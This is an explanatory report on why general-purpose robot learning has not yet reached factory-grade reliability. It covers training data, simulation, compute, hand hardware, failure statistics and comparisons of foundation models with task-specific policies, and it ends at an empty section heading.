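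Wearable recorders collect training data without a robot. Generalist AI pays people to do manual tasks while wearing what *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* calls "data hands", pincers that record small movements and images. The company had half a million hours of recordings by the time it released GEN-1 in April 2026. A person wearing the pincers can work at normal speed in an ordinary kitchen or warehouse. But a human arm bends and accelerates differently from a robot's, and two-fingered pincers can't record what five fingers do. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of such recordings, still needed training on data from real robots to adapt it to their bodies.

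Generalist AI declared in 2025 that robotics was "no longer limited by data". Its own results give a more complicated picture. GEN-0's prediction error on a task fell as the amount of pretraining data *D* grew, following the rule

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where *D_c* and *α* are constants fitted to each task. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^−α, so each further improvement of the same proportion takes twice as much data as the one before. The best success rates also came from models that had a further 550 hours or more of data on the tasks themselves. The company found that quality and diversity mattered more than sheer volume. More hours of the same few activities might therefore help very little.

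Video of people is the most plentiful source of training data for robots, but it contains no motor commands. Goldberg argued in 2025 that recovering precise finger movements from flat images would remain unsolved for the foreseeable future. In August 2026 Dyna Robotics (2026) announced DYNA-2, a policy whose initial training used more than a million hours of first-person human video and no robot data. Software tracked the hands in three dimensions and estimated the actions from wrist position and signs of grasping. The model learned to predict the next frames and actions, and Dyna then fine-tuned it on small amounts of robot data.

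Dyna trained versions of the model on different amounts of video and compared them. Topic Queue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports the average scores on 14 tasks after fine-tuning:

| Hours of human video | Average score on 14 tasks |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 28% |
| 100,000 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% |

The press release highlights a rise in success from 20% to 80–90% on precise manufacturing work, but according to Topic Queue, that figure comes from a single task. Success at turning a key in a lockbox rose even more sharply, from 0% at 100,000 hours of video to 90% at a million. The model's average score, however, was only a little over 50% after a thousandfold increase in video. If the next tenfold increase adds between 8 and 17 points, as the earlier ones did, reaching Dyna's goal of 10 million hours would raise the average to between 61% and 70%.

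Dyna designed, ran and scored these tests and has released neither the model nor the data. But the Chinese retailer JD found a similar steady improvement with up to 53,000 hours of human video, although it also used more than 8,000 hours of robot demonstrations. Approximate labels from video are evidently useful, so Goldberg's objection was too pessimistic. Even perfect tracking would not capture how hard a person squeezes, though, and a video of someone tightening a bolt looks much the same whether the bolt is loose or tight.

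Goldberg favours collecting data from robots already at work. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, sells machines that sort parcels. Over four years they sorted more than 100 million parcels and collected about 190,000 hours (22 years) of data. This is about 19 times the dataset in Goldberg's estimate, which suggests that the amount of data is only part of the problem. Nearly all of Ambi's data comes from one kind of task, so it is of limited use for teaching a robot to cook or wire a cabinet. Goldberg's plan is to let each working robot expand into related skills, as Ambi did when it moved from sorting parcels to stacking them. Conventional engineering would make the robots reliable enough to sell, and their data would improve the next version.

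If Goldberg is right, the shortage of data is a reason for narrow robots to come first, because they can earn money while they collect it. Wearable recorders and human video weaken this argument, because a company that can gather a million hours of data without selling a robot has less need to start with a narrow task such as parcel handling.

### Why simulation works better for walking than for grasping

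A simulator can run thousands of virtual robots at once, faster than real time, and record every force and joint angle. This works very well for walking and acrobatics, because a legged robot touches the ground at only a few places and most of its motion depends on its own body, whose weight and dimensions engineers know. If a foot slips slightly, the controller can correct with the next step. Developers also vary the friction and weights in the simulator so the policy can cope with a range of conditions that includes the real ones.

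Grasping depends on details that are hard to model. The contact between finger and object keeps changing, soft surfaces deform, and friction depends on microscopic roughness. According to Goldberg, an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. A grasp that looks realistic in simulation may still fail on a real object.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *GAUGE*, measured these errors directly. They recorded about 1,560 trials of simple physical events, such as bouncing balls, sliding cubes, flung cloth and twisted foam, with a motion-capture system accurate to the millimetre. They also measured the friction and stiffness of the objects. They then recreated 14 types of experiment in three widely used simulators, Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton, and compared the motions. One of their measures was the root-mean-square error

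E = √[ (1/T) Σ ‖g_sim(t) − g_real(t)‖² ]

where *g* describes the object's position or shape at time *t*, *g_real* is the average over repeated real trials, and the sum runs over all *T* moments. None of the simulators was accurate across the board. The largest errors came from sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft solid objects. Wang and colleagues left most settings at their defaults, so a team that tuned a simulator for one task could probably do better.

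Simulation has recently become much more useful for training robots to handle rigid parts with slow movements, as many factory jobs require. In *MolmoB0T* (2026), a policy trained only on 1.7 million simulated demonstrations moved unfamiliar objects and opened doors in the real world. *SimScale* (2026) reports a system that expands one human demonstration into up to 16,000 simulated ones per task. Policies trained only on this data succeeded more than 96% of the time on three real tasks, in a study with over 5,000 real trials. Goldberg's 2025 statement that simulation "doesn't seem to work" for useful handling is therefore out of date, at least for simple picking and placing.

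Humanoids that walk and handle objects at the same time are further behind. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), robots trained on 100 simulated demonstrations per task succeeded 43.3% of the time on average, compared with 46.7% for 100 real demonstrations. With 800 simulated demonstrations, the average rose to 66.7%. When the researchers changed the robot's starting point, the table or the objects, success was 69% with the larger simulated set and 23% with the real demonstrations. Simulation can supply variety that would take operators weeks to record, but a robot that fails a third of the time is still of little use to a factory.

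### Why more computing power has not closed the gap

Language models improved partly because companies greatly increased the computing power used to train them. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest robot manipulation models were typically trained with only about 1% of the computing power used for frontier AI models in other fields. It estimated the training computation of 26 manipulation models tested on real robots, fitted a trend to the largest, and compared this with the trend for frontier models.

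Some well-known robot models were even further behind. Training the first version of Figure's Helix took about 9 × 10²² arithmetic operations, while training xAI's chatbot model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 5,700 times as many. The robot trend includes systems built on existing large language models, and the totals for these systems include the language models' training. Epoch AI identified one of them, PaLM-SayCan, as an outlier.

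Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of data is a key limit on robot models. It reasons that many of the strongest ones come from laboratories that also train much larger models, and that these laboratories could have used more computing power if they had expected it to help. The inference is reasonable, but Epoch AI relied on conversations with roboticists and public comments, not on an experiment that varied the amount of data.

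Robot developers may also keep their models small because large ones respond too slowly to control joints directly. DreamZero's 14-billion-parameter model needed heavy optimisation to produce new movements seven times a second.

Computing power matters more once data is plentiful. With GEN-0's large dataset, models with one billion parameters stopped improving early, while models with six or seven billion kept improving. Generalist AI connects this to Moravec's paradox and suggests that physical skills need larger models before they improve. The 1% figure predates the biggest robot datasets, so the ratio may have changed. If data was the main obstacle, robotics could now advance quickly, because the computing power and the methods for using it already exist. Epoch AI calls this possibility a "compute overhang".

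### Hands, touch sensors and motors

Better software can't give a robot a sense of touch if its hand lacks the sensors. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* reports that a human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors and can distinguish textures that differ by a few nanometres. It compares this with one robot hand advertised with 17 touch sensors and another, from Unitree, with 94, about 180 times fewer than a human hand.

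Robot hands can also be too weak. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand. The hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 can hold 9 kilograms, and the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered research model, only 4. Robonaut 2 went into space in 2011, so newer hands may be stronger. The limit applies only to hands with many small joints. Stretch unloads heavy boxes without fingers, and a welding arm can carry far more than a person. Designers can easily make a robot strong or give it many fine movements, but it is hard to combine both in something the size of a hand.

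The difficulty comes largely from electric motors, which produce little force for their size and, when very small, turn much of their power into heat. Gearboxes increase the force but add weight and friction, which slow a robot's fingers. The British research agency ARIA is funding alternatives, including artificial muscles that contract when a current runs through them, and electronic skins that measure pressure and temperature. One of the muscles still needs a very high voltage, and all of these devices would have to survive months of factory use.

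Cameras can replace touch for some tasks. *Where Autonomy Works*, an Epoch AI assessment (Rivière and Denain, 2026), notes that a Physical Intelligence robot unlocked a door without any force sensing. The robot took about five times as long as a person. People can turn a key even in the dark because their fingers feel when it catches.

### Slow trial and error

Software can practise a maths problem millions of times and retry almost immediately after a wrong answer. A robot practising pouring water needs a real glass, several seconds for each attempt, and someone to mop up spills and reset the scene. Google once ran an "arm farm", a room of robot arms that practised around the clock, but later closed it.

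Testing is slow for the same reason. If each of SimScale's 5,000 real trials took two minutes including the reset, they would have occupied one robot for about 170 hours. To compare policies, the Toyota Research Institute ran 47,000 trials in simulation and only 1,800 on real robots. A computer can test a new version of a language model on thousands of questions overnight, but roboticists can rely on this kind of testing only as far as they trust their simulator.

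AI systems that write code and design experiments could speed up much of this work. They could improve simulators, suggest sensor layouts and search for new materials. Inference Magazine accepts this but argues that progress would still have to wait for physical prototypes. A simulation can't reliably predict, for example, how an electronic skin will hold up after a month of hard use.

### Could better software be enough?

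The main objection to blaming hardware is that people can already do a great deal with existing robots. With a headset, hand controls and a few hours of practice, a person can use a robot to fold sheets, clear a table or move boxes around a cluttered room, even though the robot still has weak motors and few touch sensors. For every task a person can complete this way, the hardware must be good enough, and the robot lacks only the software to do it on its own.

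A reader of Inference Magazine's article takes the argument further. If AI became more capable than people at everything a computer can do, it should also be able to operate an unfamiliar robot after a few hours of practice, without first spending years developing special robot software. Teleoperated robots are fairly cheap compared with wages, even though companies build them in small numbers, so such an AI would make them profitable very quickly.

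The argument also challenges the data gap as an explanation, because a human operator can learn to control a robot without 100,000 years of robot data. This shows that a system can learn the task from very little robot data. But the operator has decades of experience with a human body, and nobody knows how much of that a machine could learn from video. DYNA-2 is an early test of this idea. In one case, according to the company, it learned from 13 minutes of data to twist open a bottle cap with a pair of five-fingered hands.

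The hardware may be even more capable than it appears under teleoperation. The operator sees a flat or delayed picture and usually gets no sense of touch, while a policy can read every joint sensor directly and react sooner.

Inference Magazine replies that better control would let today's robots do some useful work, but far from everything people do. Many jobs depend on touch, such as starting a thread on a bolt, finding a loose connector behind a panel or noticing that a part has not quite clicked into place. An operator controlling the robot with a headset may manage these slowly or not at all. Other jobs need a strong grip in a small space, and better software cannot make a hand that holds at most 4 kilograms hold a 15-kilogram tool.

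Speed and durability are harder to judge from demonstrations. Robots are slow partly because their software moves them cautiously and partly because their motors limit them. Having a person operate the same robot on the same task would show how much each contributes. A ten-minute video of a robot clearing a table also doesn't show whether its fingers and cables will last through a year of shifts. Figure's 11-month deployment at BMW is better evidence, although it covers only loading metal sheets.

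The two arguments mostly apply to different jobs. The teleoperation argument is convincing for carrying totes, unloading boxes, loading machines, sorting parcels and tidying, where cameras show most of what matters and the loads are light or a simple gripper can handle them. Digit and its rivals are starting with these jobs, so better software could improve them quickly. The hardware argument is stronger for fine assembly, repairs in cramped spaces, work with heavy hand tools and anything a person does by feel. A factory owner could test which argument applies to a particular job by having a skilled operator teleoperate the robot for a full shift. If the operator keeps up with the line, the robot mainly needs a better policy; otherwise, the factory will have to wait for a better hand or rearrange the work to suit a simpler one.

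## How reliable must a robot be before a factory can use it?

A robot that succeeds 99 times out of 100 looks almost perfect in a demonstration, because the audience rarely sees more than a few dozen attempts. On a production line, the same robot may repeat its task thousands of times a day, and someone has to deal with every failure. A fast line with few staff needs a success rate of about 99.9% or better, but a lower rate is enough where the work is slower and mistakes do little harm.

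### Failures per shift

Suppose a robot handles 600 parts an hour, one every six seconds, for an eight-hour shift. That makes N = 4,800 cycles. If each cycle succeeds with probability *p*, and a person needs *m* minutes to put a failure right, the help required per shift is

H = N(1 − p)m minutes.

With two minutes of help per failure, the results are:

| Success rate | Failures per shift | Human help per shift |
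|---|---|---|
| 95% | 240 | 8 hours |
| 99% | 48 | 96 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 5 | about 10 minutes |
| 99.99% | about one every two shifts | about 1 minute |

At a 95% success rate, the robot keeps one person busy for the whole shift, so the factory may have saved no labour. At 99%, if the robot stands still while it waits for help, every 100 cycles take 12 minutes instead of 10, and the line loses a sixth of its output. Epoch AI estimates that Stretch and Vulcan succeed over 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. A robot at 99% needs help ten times as often as one at 99.9%.

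Slower robots have fewer chances to fail in a shift. At the reported 98% success rate and 40 seconds a cycle, one of the Hangzhou bearing-line humanoids would complete 720 cycles in a full shift, fail about 14 times, and need about 29 minutes of help. All 15 robots would need just over seven hours of help, or nearly one full-time job.

Success rates from separate trials can also be misleading. In a typical test, a person arranges the objects, the robot makes one attempt, and the person resets the scene. On a production line, each cycle starts from wherever the last one ended, and small errors build up until the robot faces a situation that its training did not cover. The robot company Tommoro Robotics reports in *Habilis-β* (2026) that some of its early policies did well in single trials but got worse quickly when they had to repeat the task.

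The company therefore ran its robots for an hour at a time and measured the average time between interventions. On a humanoid's logistics task, the company's own policy completed 124 cycles, succeeded 82.7% of the time and needed help every 137 seconds on average. That is about 26 interventions an hour, and if each took two minutes, they would occupy a person for 52 minutes of that hour. A version of π0.5, a general policy from Physical Intelligence, needed help every 46 seconds on the same task.

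### How errors compound over a long task

Many jobs consist of several steps that must all succeed. If a job has *k* steps and each succeeds independently with probability *s*, the whole job succeeds with probability s^k. A job with twenty steps at 99% each succeeds about 82% of the time. For that job to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time. The survey *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) gives the example of a job with fifty steps at 98% each, which succeeds only about 36% of the time.

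The steps in a real task are not independent, which can make the robot less reliable. A robot might pick up a bolt successfully but hold it by the end that has to go into the hole. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford thesis (Agia, 2026), treats this as a planning problem in which the robot should choose each movement to maximise the estimated chance that the whole sequence succeeds.

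### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a robot completes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *f*, the chance of such a run is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − f)^n = 0.05 gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) apply this to two short tests in another survey called *Physical AI*. After 20 successes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as 13.9%, and after 50 it could be as high as 5.8%. On the six-second line, 5.8% would mean about 280 failures a shift. The same limit applies to the unbroken runs that Generalist AI has published for GEN-1.

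A robot needs about 300 trials without a failure to demonstrate 99% reliability, about 3,000 for 99.9%, and about 30,000 for 99.99%. If it fails once, demonstrating 99.9% takes about 4,700 trials. The six-second line could run 3,000 cycles in five hours, but a robot that takes 40 seconds a cycle would need more than 33 hours.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, but Gao and colleagues warn that robot trials may be correlated. Three thousand cycles with one batch of parts on one afternoon provide little evidence about the next batch, or about the same line when the sun shines into the camera. Software updates add to the testing because the earlier trials tested a different system. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* recommends repeating a fixed set of tests, including the disturbances that caused earlier failures, after changes such as compressing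 the model or moving it to new hardware.

Task-specific robots have a large practical advantage in testing, because each version needs 3,000 clean trials for only one job. A robot with fifty jobs would need 150,000 per version, unless success at one job turned out to be good evidence about another.

Small samples make it hard even to tell which of two policies is better. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, reports that the margin of error around a 90% success rate is about 19 percentage points after ten trials and 6 after a hundred. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a comparison with twenty trials per policy and an 18-point gap, in which the chance that the lower-scoring policy was actually better was still more than one in ten. Scoring partial progress can reduce the number of trials needed. In one case, 18 trials were enough to establish a difference that took 80 pass-or-fail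 trials. Partial scores help developers choose between policies, but a factory still has to know how often the robot finishes the job.

### General policies on simulated production lines

Most tests of general robot policies leave out the timing and precision that a production line demands. Sung, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Industry*, added them to LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks. Their benchmark, published in October 2026, has 216 tasks of three kinds:

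- Unloading: the robot takes parts from a moving conveyor and puts them in a stationary fixture.
- Loading: it takes stationary parts and places them on a carrier that moves, stops briefly and moves on.
- Transfer: it takes parts from a moving conveyor and places them on such a carrier.

The conveyors run at about 3, 5 or 8 centimetres a second. Parts arrive every four to six seconds, a rate of 600 to 900 an hour, and the carriers stop for only 1.5 to 2.5 seconds. Parts go into a broad tray at the easiest level, into grooves made for each object at the next, and at the hardest into recesses that follow the object's shape with a clearance of 1 centimetre. The harder levels also vary the lighting, camera position and layout. A trial counts as a success only if every part, usually two or three, is in the right place when time runs out.

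Sung and colleagues tested five general policies (π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA, X-VLA and Cosmos Policy) on 36 of the tasks, starting each task from ten different arrangements. None of the policies completed any of its 360 trials. π0.5 moved 0.4% of the parts correctly, and the other four moved none correctly. Some fixtures already held correctly placed parts at the start, and four of the five policies finished with slightly fewer parts in place than they began with.

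None of these five policies had trained on the industrial tasks. Their developers had fine-tuned them on the original household tasks, so the experiment measured transfer to very different work. The results show that a factory can't put such a policy straight on a conveyor, but the experiment didn't test how well the same models would do after training for the job.

In a second experiment, Sung and colleagues started π0.5 on the original household tasks, where it succeeded 97% of the time, and added industrial conditions in stages. Success fell to 43.8% once the tasks included new surroundings, trays and moving conveyors, but still only one part. It fell to 2.1% when the robot had to move several parts in a row, and to zero at the last stage. Even three independent transfers at 43.8% each would all succeed about 8% of the time, so the need for several successes in a row explains only part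 of the drop. In 202 of the 240 trials at the last stage, the robot failed because it never properly reached a part. Some stages changed several conditions at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

To test the effect of training on industrial tasks, the team fine-tuned two copies of π0.5 and ran them on a real arm. Both copies were trained on the same 95 real demonstrations. One was also trained on 1,724 simulated household demonstrations, and the other on 1,412 simulated industrial ones. The arm had to move three toys from a conveyor into a stationary tray, in orders that did not appear in the real demonstrations. This was the easiest version of the unloading task. At each speed, each copy had 24 trials, which made 72 placements.

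| Conveyor speed and measure | Household simulation | Industrial simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cm/s: parts placed | 19 of 72 (26.4%) | 25 of 72 (34.7%) |
| 3 cm/s: trials with the third part placed | 4.2% | 16.7% |
| 5 cm/s: parts placed | 3 of 72 (4.2%) | 17 of 72 (23.6%) |
| 5 cm/s: trials with the third part placed | 0% | 20.8% |

The difference in parts placed could be chance at the slower speed, but that is much less likely at the faster speed. The copy with industrial training also did better under all five changes to lighting, camera, objects and table. When the team changed the camera setup, that copy placed 34.7% of the parts and the other placed none. Training on the right kind of task clearly helped, but the better policy still missed about two parts in three under the easiest conditions. This result used only 95 real demonstrations, so a determined developer could probably do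 much better, but it is still very far from 99.9%.

### Noticing failures while the robot is working

A robot that detects its own failure can stop, try again or call someone. Agia divides the failures of learned policies into two kinds. In an erratic failure, the robot's planned movements keep changing, and it may jitter, collide with something or knock an object over. In a progress failure, the robot moves consistently but doesn't complete the task, for example because it stalls or puts an object in the wrong place.

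Agia's system, Sentinel, has a separate detector for each. Many policies plan a short series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so that consecutive plans overlap in time. There may be several good ways to move, so the first detector samples many possible plans each time and compares their distributions over the overlap. It adds up the differences:

η = Σ D(P_i, P_i+1)

where *P_i* and *P_i+1* are the distributions from two consecutive plans for the same moments, and *D* is a statistical distance between them. An alarm goes off when *η* passes a threshold, set from successful runs so that about 5% of similar runs would trigger it. The detector needs no examples of failure. Nobody has to predict what will go wrong.

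To detect progress failures, Sentinel uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is on course, based on the video so far, a description of the task and the time elapsed. The model took about 14 seconds to answer on average. That is acceptable when a robot has stalled halfway through a long job, but on a line that handles a part every six seconds, more than two parts would pass before the answer arrived.

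The two detectors work much better together. In simulated tests where most failures were progress failures, the first detector caught 44% of them alone, and both together caught 93%. On a real robot that pushed a chair under a table, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised a false alarm on one of ten successful runs.

If that false alarm rate held on the six-second line, a robot with 99% success would set off about 475 false alarms a shift, along with 48 real ones, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Ten successful runs are too few to measure the rate well, but a useful detector for a fast line would need a false alarm rate below the robot's own failure rate. Sentinel also detects failures as they happen instead of predicting them, so it may be too late to save a dropped part.

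As a second remedy, Agia tested CUPID, a method for finding the training demonstrations that cause failures. It estimates how the policy's success rate would change if a demonstration had counted for less in training, then removes harmful demonstrations or selects helpful new ones. In one test, a robot had learned two ways to get a bin under a shelf, sliding it or picking it up. The demonstrations favoured sliding, which stopped working when the researchers changed how the weight was distributed in the bin. The original policy failed every time, while policies trained on the data CUPID chose succeeded 84% to 88% of the time. In another test, success at taking a book from a shelf rose from 44% to 84%. Each result comes from 25 trials, and all these success rates are far below what a production line needs, but the method can reveal a flawed strategy that more data of the same kind would reinforce.

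### Why a fixed task makes reliability easier

A robot with one task meets fewer unusual cases. Fixtures keep the parts in place, and engineers know every part in advance and see the same few failures often enough to study them and design a remedy. The best example is a motor factory in Pohang, South Korea, where Kim, Nguyen and colleagues automated a job that skilled workers had done by hand. They describe the work in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026). All of them work for Neuromeka, which developed the system and runs the factory.

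One robot picks up a motor, pushes three flexible cables into holes and solders them. The gap around each cable is only 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres. Engineers split the job into small steps and gave each step a test for success. Scripted movements handle the predictable steps, and learned policies handle those where the position or shape varies. Each policy was trained on less than 20 minutes of data. A stuck cable is hard to detect with cameras, so the engineers put a force sensor under the motor. When the force gets too high, the robot pulls the cable back a few millimetres and tries again.

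In just over five hours on the live line, the robot completed 322 of 324 cable operations, or 99.4%. Both failures happened because the software registered a cable as fully inserted before it was. A worker found them during routine inspection, and each took about 47 seconds to repair. The robot needed 159 seconds per motor, compared with 141 for an experienced worker.

The result is impressive but falls well short of demonstrating 99.9% reliability. With two failures in 324 operations, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.9%. Each motor needs three good connections, so a 99.4% success rate per cable means about 98% per motor. Kim and colleagues spent over a year on development and integration at the site to reach this reliability.

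Restricting the task is another way to raise reliability. *ROBOGATE* (2026) proposes limits for an arm that picks up and places objects, based on the conditions in which the arm failed in tests. The objects should weigh less than 0.94 kilograms, and the friction between gripper and object should be above a certain level, which a factory can achieve with rubber-coated grippers. Such limits are harder to apply to a general-purpose robot, because factories buy it to handle a wide range of objects.

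However, *ROBOGATE* is much too lenient for a fast line. It would approve a policy with a 92% grasp success rate, which at 600 cycles an hour would fail 384 times in an eight-hour shift. It recommends that, after installation, the factory track the last 100 cycles and issue a warning if success falls by 5%. A drop from 99.9% to 99% would multiply interventions by ten without triggering that warning.

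### When a lower success rate is good enough

The two failures in Pohang took 94 seconds to repair, about 0.5% of the running time. On the six-second line, at the same 99.4% success rate and with two minutes of help per failure, a worker would spend about an hour of every shift helping the robot. Failures took up less time in Pohang because the cycle was slower, repairs were quicker, and a worker was already there to load parts and inspect motors. Whether a cheaper robot can make up for the cost of that hour depends on wages and equipment prices.

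Retries can also make a mediocre policy useful. If a robot succeeds 95% of the time, notices every failure and can try again without having damaged anything, one retry brings it to 99.75% and two bring it to almost 99.99%. These figures hold only if the attempts are independent. A gripper that slipped because it approached at a bad angle may succeed the second time, but if the parcel is covered in oil, it will probably slip again. Each retry also takes time, so the line needs some slack or a buffer of waiting parts.

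When robots handle parcels and warehouse goods, a factory or warehouse can often plan for the remaining failures. Each robot sets difficult items aside, and one person handles those from several robots, much as people already take over from Vulcan. A 97% success rate might be acceptable if the robot leaves the other 3% of items for a person rather than crushing them or sending them to the wrong city.

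Failures that nobody notices are much more expensive. A loose cable takes 47 seconds to deal with if an inspector finds it, but the same cable inside a finished machine could lead to a repair visit or a recall. A robot that fails visibly one time in a hundred may therefore be more useful than one that fails one time in a thousand but always reports success. If a failure could injure someone, the robot has to meet separate safety requirements, however cheaply the failure can be repaired.

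## Do general robot models outperform models trained for one task?

A developer who wants a robot to fold boxes can take a robot foundation model as released and tell it to fold boxes, fine-tune that model on demonstrations of box folding, or train a new model from scratch on only those demonstrations. Fine-tuning and training from scratch both produce a specialist policy.

Fine-tuned foundation models do best in most experiments. They need fewer demonstrations than models trained from scratch and perform better when the lighting or the objects change. Without fine-tuning, foundation models do worse, sometimes worse than small models trained on a single task.

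Claims about general models often fail to distinguish between these comparisons. A fine-tuned model that beats one trained from scratch has benefited from broad training, but it may still be good at only one job. Researchers have to test the foundation model without fine-tuning to find out whether a robot could start a new job from an instruction alone.

### What broad training adds to a specialist

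The most careful comparison so far is the Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). The institute trained a foundation model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. It collected 545 of those hours itself, covering more than 500 tasks, and took the rest from other groups' datasets. For each test task, it then fine-tuned a copy of the foundation model and trained another model of the same design from scratch on that task's demonstrations. All the models controlled two robot arms with simple grippers at a table.

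The people who ran the real trials did not know which policy was moving the robot. The team randomised the order of the policies, and before each trial an operator rearranged the objects until they matched a picture laid over the camera's view. Each policy had 50 attempts at each real task in each set of conditions, and usually 200 at each simulated one, for a total of 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones. The team aimed for success rates of around 50%, because a task that every policy passes or fails doesn't show which policy is better. The absolute rates are therefore of little use to a factory, but the differences between policies are informative.

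Fine-tuned models needed only a third to a fifth of the task data to match models trained from scratch. The difference was greatest when the robot had to set a breakfast table, a long task that was not in the pretraining data. The model trained from scratch on all the demonstrations never finished the task, and the foundation model did better after fine-tuning on 15% of them. Performance also improved steadily with more pretraining data, but the team noted that a model with plenty of data on its own task might need less pretraining. A factory that makes the same product for years could collect that much data, so it has less to gain from a foundation model than a factory that changes products every month.

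The advantage was small on familiar tasks in familiar conditions. The fine-tuned model was clearly better on only three of 16 simulated tasks from its pretraining, and on 12 the difference was too small to establish which model was better. When the team changed the lighting, cameras, colours and textures, the fine-tuned model was clearly better on ten of the 16. A workcell with fixed cameras and steady lighting prevents most of these changes, so broad training loses much of its benefit there.

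Fine-tuning did not always improve performance. On one task, turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned model succeeded only 33.5% of the time and did worse than both the original foundation model and the model trained from scratch. In 89 of 200 attempts, the robot never left its starting position. On the five long real-world tasks, which included slicing an apple and fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle, the fine-tuned models completed more of the steps on four tasks but were clearly better at finishing the whole task on only two.

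The comparison has two weaknesses. The statistics don't account for random variation in training, so a second run on the same data might have given a somewhat different result. The Toyota team also found after the tests that it had scaled some of the pretraining data wrongly. A smaller check suggested that the error made little difference in ordinary conditions but slightly worsened the foundation model's performance in changed ones. The team warns that many of the effects it found would have been undetectable with the usual number of trials, and that many robotics papers may be measuring noise.

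GEN-1, the April 2026 model from Generalist, has much higher success rates after fine-tuning on about an hour of robot data per task. Its base model trained on no robot data at all, so in that hour it has to learn both the task and how to use the robot's body. Generalist compared it with GEN-0, its predecessor, and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining:

| Task | GEN-1 | GEN-0 | GEN-0 without pretraining |
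|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 99% | 50% | 2% |
| Folding boxes | 99% | 81% | 13% |
| Packing phones | 99% | 62% | 42% |
| Average | 99% | 64% | 19% |

The rise from 19% to 64% is the fairest measure of pretraining here, because both versions of GEN-0 have the same design. The further rise to 99% with GEN-1 also reflects more data and computing power, trial-and-error training, and new techniques for choosing movements while the robot runs. The company doesn't show how much each contributed.

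The version without pretraining is also a weak baseline. GEN-0 was designed for hundreds of thousands of hours of data, and large models of this kind usually do badly when trained on a small dataset. A team building a task-specific robot would choose a smaller model and engineer the task around it. GEN-1 has not been compared with a system like the cable-soldering robot in Pohang, which completed 99.4% of its operations.

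Generalist also published long runs without human help. GEN-1 packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row, serviced vacuum cleaners and folded boxes more than 200 times each, packed phones more than 100 times, folded 86 T-shirts, and sorted car parts into kits for over an hour. After n attempts without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. That upper limit is about 0.17% for the blocks, 1.5% for the boxes and 3.5% for the T-shirts.

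Generalist chose these tasks, so 99% is not an estimate of GEN-1's success rate on a new one. The company says that some tasks it has tried don't reach this rate, and that others would need even higher reliability or speed to be useful. It calls GEN-1's level "mastery of simple physical tasks". On the two tasks Generalist timed, GEN-1 was much faster than GEN-0. It folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for GEN-0, and can work faster than the people who demonstrated the job. The company also warns that a robot's improvised movements can be a liability, because its owner may not want it to reach out and catch a falling part, for example.

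### Familiar chores in unfamiliar homes

Before testing Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes, Figure fine-tuned it for all the chores. According to PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, the company made three policies from one base model, for tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. Only the homes and the objects were new. The test therefore measured how well fine-tuned models transfer to new places, which matters to anyone who wants to install the same robot at many sites. It did not measure how well a general model does chores without fine-tuning.

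In a longer account released on the day of Adcock's announcement, Figure reported that its robots completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A policy trained on the same task data but not pretrained on Index, Figure's dataset of human behaviour, succeeded in 9% of trials. No test task made up more than 1.9% of Index, and the evaluation was blind.

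腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that Figure scored the trials strictly. To pass the tidying task, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, with no credit for putting away only 12. A single safety intervention also counted as a failure. If a robot had a 96% chance of putting away each of 14 toys, independently of the others, it would put them all away in only 56% of trials.

The 9% policy was again a weak baseline, because it started from random numbers and learned only from the task data. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, is a better comparison because it had started from an existing model of images and text. According to 爱范儿, Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate with half as much task data, even though Helix 02 had worked at a single site where Figure had collected training data. This suggests that broad training can replace much of the data a developer would otherwise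 have to collect at each new site.

The robots are still far from useful for housework. They failed 44% of the time, and 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a demonstration in which folding four towels took more than five minutes. Nobody outside Figure has repeated the test. For a factory, the relative result is more interesting than the 56% success rate. Parcels and totes vary less than bedding, and a warehouse operator with 50 similar buildings would save a lot of work if a policy trained in a few of them also worked in the rest.

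### Foundation models without fine-tuning

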